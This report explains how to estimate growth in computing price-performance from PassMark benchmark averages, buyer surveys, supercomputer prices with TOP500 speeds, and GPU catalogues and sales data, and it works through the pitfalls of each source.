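PassMark also publishes the average processor score of all the PCs tested each year. In February 2025, these averages were lower than the year before, for the first time since the series began in 2004. The 2025 figures covered only 41 days (Club386, *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years*, 2025). The scores and the number of results below come from Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025).

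| Type | Average score, 2024 | Average score, early 2025 | Change | Results per day, 2024 | Results per day, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 26,436 | 26,311 | −0.5% | 508 | 1,166 |
| Laptop | 14,632 | 14,130 | −3.4% | 277 | 623 |

The averages had risen by 9.5% for desktops and 13.9% for laptops in 2024, according to TechSpot (2025). The midpoint of the 2025 period was a little over half a year after the midpoint of 2024, so at those rates the averages should have been about 5% and 7% higher. The gap between the expected and reported averages is therefore larger than the reported fall.

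Chance could explain the fall for desktops but not the fall for laptops. If individual scores have a standard deviation of half the average, the desktop fall is less than two standard errors and the laptop fall is about ten standard errors.

For the average score to fall, people had to test slower machines than before, or the same machines had to score lower. TechSpot suggested that processors had stopped improving, and the fastest desktop chip of 2023 was indeed still the fastest, but a lack of faster chips would only flatten the average.

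PassMark suggested that Windows 11 might be lowering scores. If another fifth of laptop testers had moved to Windows 11 since 2024, their scores would have had to fall by 17% to lower the laptop average by 3.4%. TechSpot notes that people generally consider the difference between Windows 10 and 11 marginal. An operating-system effect should also have lowered desktop scores by a similar percentage.

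A new version of the benchmark may have contributed. In August 2024 PassMark's *Year on Year Performance* listed versions 5 to 10 of the test as its sources. By February 2025 the list included version 11, as quoted in The FPS Review's *PassMark Reports Its First Yearly Drop in Average CPU Performance Since 2004* (2025). But a new version too would probably have affected desktops and laptops alike.

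A change in who tested their computers fits the data best. Unless PassMark changed how it counted results, they arrived more than twice as fast in early 2025 as in 2024. If the usual testers' laptop scores had risen by the expected 7%, the additional testers' laptops would have to be about 18% slower than the usual testers' to produce the reported average. This is quite plausible, since people could have been buying cheaper or more energy-efficient laptops, as PassMark also suggested.

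The time of year is a weaker explanation. PassMark warns that its data are less accurate in the first weeks of a year, but it did not remember the same effect in earlier years, according to Notebookcheck (2025). Researchers estimating growth should still leave out the current year until it is complete.

PassMark's testers are also unusual. PassMark's *CPU Benchmarks* notes that people who submit results often like to overclock, or run a processor faster than its maker intended. For the popular Core i5-2500K, overclocked results averaged 27% higher than the rest. PassMark tries to put overclocked results in a separate chart but cannot identify all of them. A constant share of overclockers would not affect the growth rate. But if their share fell from 30% to 10%, and overclocking raised each of their scores by 27%, the average score would drop by 5% with no change in hardware.

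### Asking people what they bought

A survey can collect the prices that the other sources lack. For each computer, it should record the purchase date, the price, the exact processor and graphics card models, and what else the price included. It should also record whether the computer was new or used, and whether it was a laptop or a desktop. Each person should report at least two computers.

The researcher then looks up the scores from one version of one benchmark. This works for machines that people no longer own, and it avoids differences in operating systems and settings. The exact model matters because makers reuse names. For example, PassMark's charts had an entry called just "Pentium III" that covered several models of different speeds.

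The reason to ask for two computers is that people differ in taste and budget. One person always looks for bargains, while another pays extra for a quiet, thin laptop. If a buyer's performance per dollar is always half the average, the ratio between that buyer's two computers still shows the true growth. In logarithms, the model is

ln(performance per dollar) = buyer's usual level + g × year + random variation

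Subtracting a buyer's first purchase from the second removes the usual level. To combine buyers, the researcher calculates

g = sum of (years apart × log gain) / sum of (years apart)^2

where the log gain is the natural logarithm of the later performance per dollar divided by the earlier one. Three invented buyers show how much this can matter.

| Buyer | First purchase (score per dollar) | Second purchase (score per dollar) | Years apart | Log gain |
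|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2012 (10) | 2018 (30) | 6 | 1.099 |
| B | 2016 (8) | 2020 (16) | 4 | 0.693 |
| C | 2020 (12) | 2025 (30) | 5 | 0.916 |

The numerator is 13.95 and the denominator is 77, so g is 0.181, or growth of 20% a year. Fitting each buyer's purchases separately gives 19% or 20%. A single line fitted to all six purchases, ignoring who made them, gives only 9%, because Buyer A gets the most for the money and also made the earliest purchases, which makes the early years look too good.

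When people report more than two computers, the researcher can subtract each buyer's average year and average logarithm from the values for each of their purchases, then fit one line to all the adjusted data.

This comparison does not control for changes in a buyer's habits. A useful check is to repeat the calculation with only the pairs in which the buyer chose the same type of computer and spent a similar amount, adjusted for inflation.

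### How many people, and how far back

The number of people needed depends on how much individual purchases vary. In Cannon's list of computers, the scatter around the line was 0.71 in logarithms. With that much scatter and two purchases five years apart, each person's growth rate has a standard error of about 0.20 (0.71 × √2 / 5). If true growth is 20% a year, a survey of 25 people would typically give a 95% interval of about 10% to 30%, and one of 400 people about 18% to 22%. If the purchases were ten years apart instead of five, 100 people would give the same precision as 400.

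Surveying more people does not remove effects that they all share. IDC (2026), a market research company, forecast that the average PC would cost 18.3% more in 2026 because of the memory shortage. Growth calculated from one buyer's 2021 and 2026 computers would then be 16% a year instead of 20%. If many people made their latest purchase in 2026, the survey's overall estimate would be too low, and its interval would not reflect the error. Spreading the purchases over many years reduces this problem.

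Asking about older computers also makes the answers less reliable, because people forget what they paid. Random errors have little effect. If remembered prices are typically off by 20% in either direction, the scatter rises only from 0.71 to 0.74. Errors that most people make in the same direction matter much more. If people remember the price of their older computer as 20% lower than it was, the estimate of annual growth falls by about 5 percentage points for purchases five years apart and about 3 points for purchases ten years apart.

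Order emails, receipts and card statements prevent most errors from misremembered prices. The survey should ask where each price and purchase date came from, so that researchers can compare growth rates based on records with those based on memory. Small errors in dates matter too. If a buyer reports four and a half years between purchases that were five years apart, growth of 20% a year will be estimated as 22%.

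### Enthusiasts and duplicates

Computer enthusiasts are easy to recruit and likely to have good records, so they will be over-represented in almost any voluntary survey. Comparing each person's computers only with their own earlier ones corrects for enthusiasts buying faster machines, but not for any difference in how quickly those machines improve from one purchase to the next.

Suppose enthusiasts see growth of 25% a year and other buyers 15%. If enthusiasts are 80% of the respondents but 10% of buyers, the survey's average is 23%, while the average for all buyers is 16%. The researcher can correct this by weighting each group by its share of actual sales, if the survey includes enough ordinary buyers. Recruiting through workplaces or a general survey panel would find more of them than posting on a hardware forum.

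Requiring two purchases also excludes people who have owned only one computer and over-represents those who replace theirs often. Asking about computers that a parent or employer bought for the respondent would bring in some of the excluded people, but only if they know the price.

Duplicate entries make a survey look more precise than it is. Two people in a household may both report the family computer, or one person may fill in the form twice. If every respondent appeared twice, the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.4. The researcher should look for entries with the same model, month and price. Many people buy the same popular computer, so the researcher should check that matching entries come from the same household before deleting any.

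One owner may upload many benchmark scores while adjusting a single computer, so each computer should count only once. The same processor can also appear under two names. PassMark's charts listed a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Quad both with and without its model number, Q6600, probably because Intel had sold two versions of it. A researcher who matches survey answers to scores by name has to decide in advance which entry to use, or average the two.

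## Using laboratory supercomputers

Government laboratories buy supercomputers with public money, so official announcements and the trade press often report what they cost. Most also have a published speed on the same benchmark, LINPACK, which measures how quickly a machine solves a large set of equations. These records cover several decades without the changes in benchmark version that complicate consumer data. However, there are few machines, and their prices are much harder to establish than their speeds.

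### What the records contain

The TOP500 list, published every June and November since 1993, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a result. TOP500 (2026) gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the speed the machine reached on the LINPACK benchmark, and Rpeak is the theoretical peak calculated from its specifications.

The entry for the current leader, China's LineShine, lists an Rmax of 2.198 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) and a peak of 2.736. According to TOP500, the machine solved about 37.6 million equations, which takes roughly 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so the run lasted about four and a half hours. The entry also lists power use and software but has no field for price.

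Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in the November 2026 TOP500 list. Three machines at US national laboratories came next, followed by Germany's JUPITER Booster at 1.000 exaFLOP/s. Each of the top four has at least a budget or a reported price.

| Machine | Measured speed (exaFLOP/s) | Peak speed (exaFLOP/s) | Measured as share of peak | Price | Measured FLOP/s per dollar |
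|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | about $470 million (early plan) | 4.7 billion |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | $600 million | 3.0 billion |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | about $600 million | 2.3 billion |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | $500 million before a write-off | 2.0 billion |

LineShine's price is the least reliable. The Shenzhen centre planned to spend 3 billion yuan, about $470 million, on a machine ten times as fast as Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest computer. LineShine arrived years later and is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight, so it may have cost a very different amount. Sources also disagree about Frontier's price. The trade publication The Next Platform used a budget of $500 million and later reported that the government spent 20% more, while Epoch AI lists a reported cost of $200 million.

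The ranking depends on the measure. El Capitan would still be first by peak speed. On a benchmark that allows shorter number formats, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s and LineShine 7.92, according to TOP500. Peak speeds are not always certain either. In Dongarra (2026), *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, gives El Capitan's peak as 2.74 exaFLOP/s, 3% below the TOP500 figure.

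Growth rates also depend on the benchmark. LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on LINPACK but 59 times as fast on HPCG, which depends more on moving data. The two machines first appeared on the list ten years apart, so growth was 37% a year on LINPACK and 50% a year on HPCG.

The list also leaves out some of the largest machines. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) describes two Chinese computers that passed one exaFLOP/s in 2021, before Frontier, but that China did not publicise. More recently, companies have put much of their new hardware into AI clusters that never appear on the list. Only 27 systems on the list were new in November 2026, the fewest ever. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4% in six months, or 9% a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the AI computing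 power sold each quarter.

### From the Cray-1 to El Capitan

The Cray-1 created the market for supercomputers in the 1970s. It could perform 160 million FLOP/s and cost nearly $8 million in 1977, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars according to Hackaday. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Its $600 million price dates from 2019, so the comparison uses 2019 dollars for both machines. El Capitan arrived in 2024, 47 years after the date of the Cray-1 price.

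1. The Cray-1 delivered 160 million / 33 million = 4.85 FLOP/s per dollar.
2. El Capitan delivers (1.809 × 10^18) / (600 × 10^6) = 3.0 billion FLOP/s per dollar.
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives a gain of 622 million times.
4. Yearly growth is (622 million)^(1/47) − 1 = 54%, a doubling time of 1.6 years.

This calculation compares El Capitan's measured speed with the Cray-1's peak speed. The Next Platform's *Show Me The Money* notes that programs struggled to reach even half of peak on the old Cray machines. Using measured speed for both machines, or peak speed for both, raises the growth rate slightly.

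| Speed of the Cray-1 | Speed of El Capitan | Gain per constant dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Measured | 622 million times | 53.9% |
| Peak | Peak | 970 million times | 55.3% |
| Half of peak (assumed) | Measured | 1.24 billion times | 56.1% |

The choice of speed matters little over 47 years. Not adjusting for inflation has a larger effect, lowering the first result to 49%. Dating El Capitan by its 2019 announcement instead of its 2024 arrival would raise the first result to 62%, because the same gain would then have taken 42 years. El Capitan was also about 1.9 times as fast on delivery as announced in 2019, so a researcher should use the delivered speed with the delivery date.

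Mistakes with large units can distort estimates far more. Hackaday reported that El Capitan would have over 9,000 times the computing power of a Cray-1, but readers pointed out that the correct figure was over 9 billion. The 9,000-fold figure would make price-performance appear to have grown only 14% a year. Trade articles contain similar mistakes, such as pricing a $188 million supercomputer at $188 billion and listing an exascale machine's measured speed as 1.22 petaflops, a thousandth of the intended figure. Researchers can catch most of these errors by multiplying the price per FLOP/s by the speed and comparing the result with the reported price.

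### Separating spending from price-performance

El Capitan is 11.3 billion times as fast as the Cray-1. It cost 18.2 times as much in constant dollars and delivers 622 million times as much speed per dollar:

11.3 billion = 18.2 × 622 million

Speed grew 64% a year, spending 6.4% and price-performance 54%. Multiplying the yearly growth factors for spending and price-performance gives the factor for speed (1.064 × 1.54 = 1.64). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about an eighth of the total gain in speed.

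The Next Platform has made similar comparisons several times. Its 2015 article projected that between 1977 and 2018 peak speed would rise 1.125 billion-fold and speed per dollar 225 million-fold, so spending would rise fivefold. But the comparison ended with a planned version of Aurora, with a peak speed of 0.18 exaFLOP/s, that Intel and Cray never built.

The Next Platform's 2018 update, *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*, ended with planned machines of 1.3 exaFLOP/s. It estimated that they would be 8.1 billion times as fast as the Cray-1 and cost 13.6 times as much. Speed per dollar would then rise about 600 million-fold, close to the result for El Capitan as delivered.

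Splitting the period at a few well-known machines shows that both spending and price-performance grew unevenly. The prices for the first three machines below come from The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*. That article labels them as 2023 dollars, but its Cray-1 price matches the 2018-dollar price implied by the 2018 article, so the table treats all three as 2018 dollars. El Capitan's price is in 2019 dollars, which are worth nearly the same as 2018 dollars.

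| Machine | Year | Peak FLOP/s | Price | Speed growth per year since previous machine | Spending growth | Price-performance growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1977 | 160 million | $36.8 million | | | |
| Cray X-MP/48 | 1986 | 833 million | $46 million | 20% | 2% | 17% |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.3 trillion | $72 million | 95% | 4% | 87% |
| Summit | 2018 | 207 quadrillion | about $207 million | 77% | 5% | 68% |
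| El Capitan | 2024 | 2.82 quintillion | $600 million | 55% | 19% | 29% |

The rapid growth after 1986 came with a change in how companies built supercomputers. Cray's machines used a few specially designed processors. From the early 1990s, laboratories moved to large numbers of cheap microprocessors working in parallel. McCoy, Clouse and Neely recount in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995* that Eugene Brooks of Livermore had predicted this change in a 1989 talk.

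Since 2018, laboratories have relied much more on higher spending. Price-performance grew only 29% a year, although Summit's unusually low price exaggerates the slowdown. The government had fixed Summit's budget four years earlier, before memory and graphics processors became more expensive. The Next Platform estimated that building the same machine in 2018 would have cost a lot more. If Summit had cost 30% more, later growth would have been 35% a year. Using El Capitan's measured speed with Summit's peak speed would lower the growth rate from 29% to 20%.

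Epoch AI estimates that spending on the leading AI supercomputers grew even faster, by 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which analysed the same collection of machines, found that their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 shows that price-performance grew about 32% a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance, compared with an eighth of the growth between the Cray-1 and El Capitan.

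The fitted rate is safer to use than one calculated from only the most expensive machines. In Epoch AI's data, the most expensive machine was Frontier in June 2022, at $200 million, and xAI's Colossus in June 2025, at over $7 billion. Those prices imply that spending grew 3.3-fold a year. If Frontier cost $600 million instead, the rate falls to 2.3-fold.

AI machines also don't belong in a series of 64-bit speeds. If the 200,000 or so chips in Colossus were all Nvidia H100s, their combined 64-bit peak would be about 13 exaFLOP/s, or 1.9 billion FLOP/s per dollar. El Capitan's peak is 4.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Adding Colossus to the series would make price-performance appear to fall, but xAI bought those chips for arithmetic with shorter numbers, which they do much faster.

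Demand for AI chips now affects laboratories too. Oak Ridge expects its next machine, Discovery, in 2028. The Next Platform estimates its peak at about 6.8 exaFLOP/s and guesses that it would cost $4 billion to buy, but also mentions a reported price of $500 million. Between El Capitan and Discovery, speed per dollar would fall 22% a year at the higher price or grow 30% a year at the lower one. The government may avoid the full purchase price by renting only part of the machine, in which case no single contract price would cover the whole machine.

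### What a contract price includes

#### Two machines under one contract

Livermore bought ASCI Purple and BlueGene/L from IBM under one $290 million budget and installed both in 2005. Purple was meant to run nuclear weapons simulations at 100 trillion FLOP/s. BlueGene/L was an experimental design that used much less power for its speed.

The laboratory spent just over $60 million on BlueGene/L, including file storage, and planned to spend the other $230 million on Purple. While IBM was developing Purple, the laboratory's engineers built a cheaper cluster, called Thunder, that came second on the TOP500 in June 2004. One of them, Mark Seager, estimated that a cluster four times as large would cost about $80 million. Livermore used this alternative to renegotiate, and IBM supplied a redesigned Purple for less than $150 million, with a peak of 93 trillion FLOP/s.

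Dividing the two machines' combined peak, 453 trillion FLOP/s, by the budget gives 1.6 million FLOP/s per dollar. This describes neither machine well:

| Machine and price | Peak FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|
| BlueGene/L at $60 million | 6.0 million |
| Purple at its planned $230 million | 0.40 million |
| Purple at $150 million | 0.62 million |
| Both at $290 million | 1.6 million |

BlueGene/L offered about ten times as much peak speed per dollar as Purple. But each of its processors had little memory, and Livermore's programmers had to rework their code to run on BlueGene/L. Weapons designers valued Purple for its memory speed, file storage and reliability, which peak speed does not measure. The Next Platform's tables divide the budget between the two machines by the publication's own judgement, so both data points depend partly on that judgement.

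Upgrades eventually raised BlueGene/L's peak speed from 360 trillion to 596 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the later speed by the original price would overstate its price-performance by about two-thirds, because that price doesn't include the upgrades.

The $290 million budget is also poor evidence of a price trend, because officials set it by using Moore's law to extrapolate from the price of an earlier machine at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. An estimate of how quickly computing became cheaper that relies on this budget will partly reflect the officials' assumption.

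#### Aurora's write-off

Aurora was due at Argonne National Laboratory in 2018, but Intel changed its design twice and delivered it in 2023. Because of the delays, Intel wrote off $300 million on the $500 million deal. The Next Platform subtracts the whole write-off and puts the price at $200 million, or about $100 per trillion FLOP/s of peak speed. At the full $500 million, it would be about $250 per trillion FLOP/s.

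Summit cost about $1,000 per trillion FLOP/s in 2018. From Summit to Aurora, performance per dollar grew 58% a year if the write-off is subtracted from Aurora's price, and 32% a year if it is not. The higher figure mostly reflects a supplier's loss, and a later buyer could not expect the same discount. A forecaster should use the $500 million price to estimate the trend in technology, and the lower price only to describe what the laboratory paid, if it did pay that little.

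Other laboratory prices can be unusually low as well. According to The Next Platform, suppliers break even at best on most of these machines and sell many at a loss, because the machines also serve as research and development projects. A company buying a smaller version would pay more per FLOP/s, and a supplier's willingness to take a loss can change with each contract.

#### Buildings, storage and development

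Some prices include much more than the computer. The Horizon project at the Texas Advanced Computing Center has a budget of $457 million, which covers data centre changes, space, power and cooling as well as the machine. The Next Platform estimates that the machine accounts for about $200 million. Using the full budget instead of this estimate would more than halve the machine's calculated speed per dollar.

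Livermore's building, power and cooling costs were separate from the prices of its machines. The building for Purple and BlueGene/L cost about $91 million, and later expanding power and cooling for El Capitan and its successor cost just under $100 million. Adding $100 million to El Capitan's price lowers its measured speed per dollar from 3.0 billion to 2.6 billion FLOP/s. Livermore and Oak Ridge also shared the cost of a development contract for their two machines. Announcements often don't make clear whether a price includes development work, storage or later upgrades.

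If an early price excludes the building and a price five years later includes it, a difference as large as Horizon's would make true growth of 30% a year look like 10%. Over the 47 years from the Cray-1 to El Capitan, the same difference would lower estimated annual growth by less than 3 percentage points.

For each machine, a researcher should record a low and a high price and what each includes. Calculating growth twice, once with the low price for the earliest machine and the high price for the latest, and once with the reverse, shows whether the prices are precise enough for the period being studied.

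### AI Impacts' estimate of $3 per billion FLOP/s

AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) combined TOP500 speeds with prices for nine of the ten fastest machines. The researchers considered their price sources less credible than the speed data. TaihuLight was the best value at $2.94 per billion measured FLOP/s, which implies a total price of about $273 million.

This was about a hundred times the price of peak performance on some graphics cards. AI Impacts did not know why the gap was so large, since measured speed is usually closer to half of peak. Three differences between the figures can explain most of it:

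- **Measured and peak speed.** TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on LINPACK, according to Dongarra. At peak, its price falls from $2.94 to $2.18 per billion FLOP/s, which accounts for a factor of 1.35.
- **A complete machine and a single part.** Nvidia's $5,700 P100, a data-centre chip, performed about 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which works out to $1.14 per billion. TaihuLight's price at peak was 1.9 times as high, but it also covered the network, cabinets and other equipment that a working supercomputer needs.
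- **Number format.** LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, while sellers of graphics cards normally quote 32-bit speeds. Nvidia's gaming cards of the time performed 64-bit arithmetic at only 1/32 of their 32-bit speed. Going from the P100's price to 3 cents requires a factor of about 39, and the difference in format explains most of that. Gaming cards were also cheaper than data-centre chips.

The three factors multiply to about 100 (1.35 × 1.9 × 39). The split is approximate because TaihuLight used Chinese processors instead of P100s, and its price may include part of the cost of developing them. But it suggests that a laboratory could not have saved 99% by buying gaming cards instead, because the cards would have lost most of their price advantage in 64-bit simulations and the laboratory would still have needed to connect them.

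A developer of AI programs that use 32-bit numbers could have kept much more of the saving. For that developer, TaihuLight's price was a poor guide to the cost of computing in 2017, even if the price and the LINPACK result were both accurate.

Suppose a price-performance series begins with a supercomputer and ends ten years later with a gaming card. If gaming cards offered 100 times as much performance per dollar as supercomputers throughout the decade, the series would show growth of 58% a year even if neither type of hardware had improved.

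AI Impacts estimated that the lowest supercomputer price per FLOP/s had roughly halved in four to five years, meaning that performance per dollar grew 15% to 19% a year. The researchers considered this rate uncertain because they had only nine machines, which showed no consistent trend. The 2011 K computer, for instance, cost much more per FLOP/s than earlier machines.

Prices have since fallen faster than that. El Capitan cost about $0.33 per billion measured FLOP/s, a ninth as much as TaihuLight. TaihuLight first appeared on the list in 2016, so price-performance grew 31% a year over the eight years to 2024, without adjusting for inflation. This is close to the 29% a year from Summit to El Capitan at peak speed. Both estimates use El Capitan's price, though, so an error in it would affect both.

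## Using chip catalogues and sales records

A chip catalogue lists each model once, with its speed and price, so a graphics card that hardly anyone bought counts as much as one that sold millions. Sales records let a researcher give popular chips more weight. Estimated growth rates depend heavily on whether the researcher does this and on which models they include.

### A catalogue of 470 graphics processors

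In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published a study of GPU price-performance with Epoch AI. They merged a list of 223 models from the Median Group, a small research organisation, with another list of 413. After removing duplicates, near-identical versions and everything released before 2006, they had 470 GPUs released up to 2021. They divided each GPU's peak speed for 32-bit numbers by its price and fitted a line to the logarithms of the results, both for all the GPUs and for two smaller groups.

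| GPUs counted | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% (29% to 36%) |
| Used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% (25% to 57%) |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% (22% to 31%) |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the 33% annual growth rate for GPUs in general to the 40% rate for machine learning GPUs, although they were mainly interested in AI. The 26 machine learning GPUs came from 75 papers on milestone AI models. The older ones were average value for their time, while the latest were among the best value available. AI laboratories may have started spending more on top GPUs, which would raise the growth rate even if GPUs in general improved no faster. The change in buying habits would not have to be large, because the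 difference between 33% and 40% a year amounts to a factor of only 1.7 over ten years. The sample is also too small to show that the two rates differ.

The study describes the slower growth of the best GPUs as statistically significant, but the evidence is borderline. If the two groups were independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. They are not independent, because the best GPUs are also among the 470. The study concludes that a doubling time below two years or above three is implausible.

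They also checked whether the 470 GPUs with known prices were unusual. Speeds were available for 1,848 GPUs, with or without a price, and grew at almost the same rate as the speeds of the 470. This makes a biased sample less likely, but it cannot show whether the missing prices followed the same trend as the known ones.

### Why earlier estimates ranged so widely

The Median Group estimated in 2018 that GPU price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, or grew 59% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found errors, which the Median Group corrected, but they do not describe them in their study. They also distrusted the oldest speeds in the Median Group's list because manufacturers did not publish FLOP/s for most GPUs before 2006, so the source of those numbers was unclear. Those GPUs also lacked the features that let programmers use later ones for general computing.

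Errors in early values can greatly change an estimated growth rate. Suppose price-performance truly grew 33% a year for 12 years, but the first speed in the series was recorded at one-ninth of its true value. Growth between the end points would then appear to be about 60% a year.

At the slow end, the 2022 study gives a doubling time of 4.4 years from work by Asya Bergal, but this number appears to come from a conversion mistake. Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that the lowest launch price per FLOP/s fell about 17% a year. After a 17% fall, a dollar buys 1 / 0.83 = 1.20 times as much, so price-performance grew 20% a year and doubled every 3.7 years. Treating the 17% fall as 17% growth gives 4.4 years. The study's other two figures for Bergal are consistent with the same mistake.

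| Arithmetic measured | Yearly fall in price per FLOP/s | Doubling time in the 2022 study | Doubling time after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17% | 4.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 16-bit | 26% | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 16-bit, combined multiply and add | 46% | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |

After the correction, Bergal's 16-bit result matches the doubling time of about 2.3 years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for the 91 GPUs with 16-bit data. An arithmetic mistake therefore caused much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies at 16 bits.

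Bergal's preferred estimate for 32-bit speed was slower still, at tenfold in 17 years, a doubling time of 5.1 years. It used shop prices for GPUs from 2011 to early 2020, taken from 38,138 price records on PassMark. AI Impacts removed the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period, because some very low prices applied to only one or a few cards. Shop prices include discounts on older cards, and at the start of 2011 the best shop price was already lower than the best launch price, which left less room for improvement. The starting year also matters, since launch prices give a tenfold gain in 13.5 years if the series starts in 2011 and 12.5 years if it starts in 2007.

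Demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but this does not explain the slow trend. Using only data up to the end of 2016 gives a tenfold gain in about 16 years, almost the same as for the full period.

The number format accounts for a larger difference. At launch prices, the cheapest 32-bit computing had stayed at 3 cents per billion FLOP/s since 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU, and nobody claimed it. Meanwhile, Nvidia had added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers in one operation. They improved 16-bit price-performance by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly a factor of three. Spread over five years, that improvement adds about 26% a year.

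Bergal suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly catching up as designers gave it more of the chip, so its performance could grow more slowly once that shift ended. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu objected that Bergal had fitted the trend to only nine record values, so a single new chip could change the result considerably.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, shows how much the choice of number format and a small sample of chips can raise an estimate. Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in AI speed between 2016 and 2024, or more than doubling every year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that this compares 16-bit speed on the first chip with 4-bit speed on the last. The 4-bit speed is also only reached when at least half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Shorter numbers account for a factor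 of about four and skipping zeros for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. This figure measures growth in speed and doesn't account for higher prices.

### Counting only data-centre chips

Gaming cards make up much of a general GPU catalogue, but AI companies mostly buy data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) therefore examined 47 chips used for machine learning. Within a given number format, the speed of new chips doubled every 2.3 years. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores made them a further ten times faster.

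Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, estimated price-performance for leading data-centre chips. Epoch AI calculated the price of one chip by dividing the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price includes a share of the equipment that connects the chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia chips and found faster growth. They collected data on 102 data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a line to the logarithms of each measure.

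| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 41% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 31% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. With inflation of 2.5% a year, 16-bit speed per constant dollar would have grown 44% a year and 32-bit speed 35%. The slow growth in memory per dollar matters because running AI models often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

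Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT give two reasons why their rates differ from Epoch AI's earlier ones. Epoch AI included about 170 devices from many makers and gave those that few people use the same weight as Nvidia's most popular chips. Epoch AI also analysed Tensor Cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues put both in one series, using 32-bit speed for chips that had no 16-bit circuits and Tensor Core speed for chips that had Tensor Cores.

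The second choice can have a large effect, because a tenfold gain from a new kind of circuit adds 14% a year when spread over 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues include the gain because Tensor Cores and ordinary units compete for space on the chip, so a trend in ordinary units alone leaves out what designers did with the rest of that space. This is a good reason to count the gain in a history of hardware, but a forecaster who extends the 41% into the future also assumes that designers will keep finding gains of that size.

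Speed per dollar grew more slowly for the fastest chip of each year than for the full list of 102 chips. The fastest chip's 16-bit speed grew 69% a year and its price grew 23%, so its speed per dollar grew about 37% a year (1.69 / 1.23). Across the full list, prices grew only 15% a year. Buyers pay extra to have the most computing power in one device, so the fastest chip is a poor guide to value.

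Prices are the weakest part of this data. Nvidia rarely publishes an official price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. The researchers left out about a third of the GPUs when calculating growth in performance per dollar because they could not find precise prices for them.

### Weighting chips by what buyers spend

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate avoids giving rarely used chips too much weight. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

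performance per dollar = sum of (performance of chip × units sold) / sum of (price of chip × units sold)

The estimate covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. It measures performance as Total Processing Performance, which is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits. Prices are for the chip or card, without the server. Epoch AI converts spending to 2025 dollars using consumer prices.

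The formula gives the same answer as averaging each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending, so anyone can reproduce the result from the published table. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent the following amounts.

| Chip | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Spending × performance per dollar |
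|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.32, so the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at that price. The first quarter of 2023 has only three rows:

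(0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28) / 3.78 = 0.92

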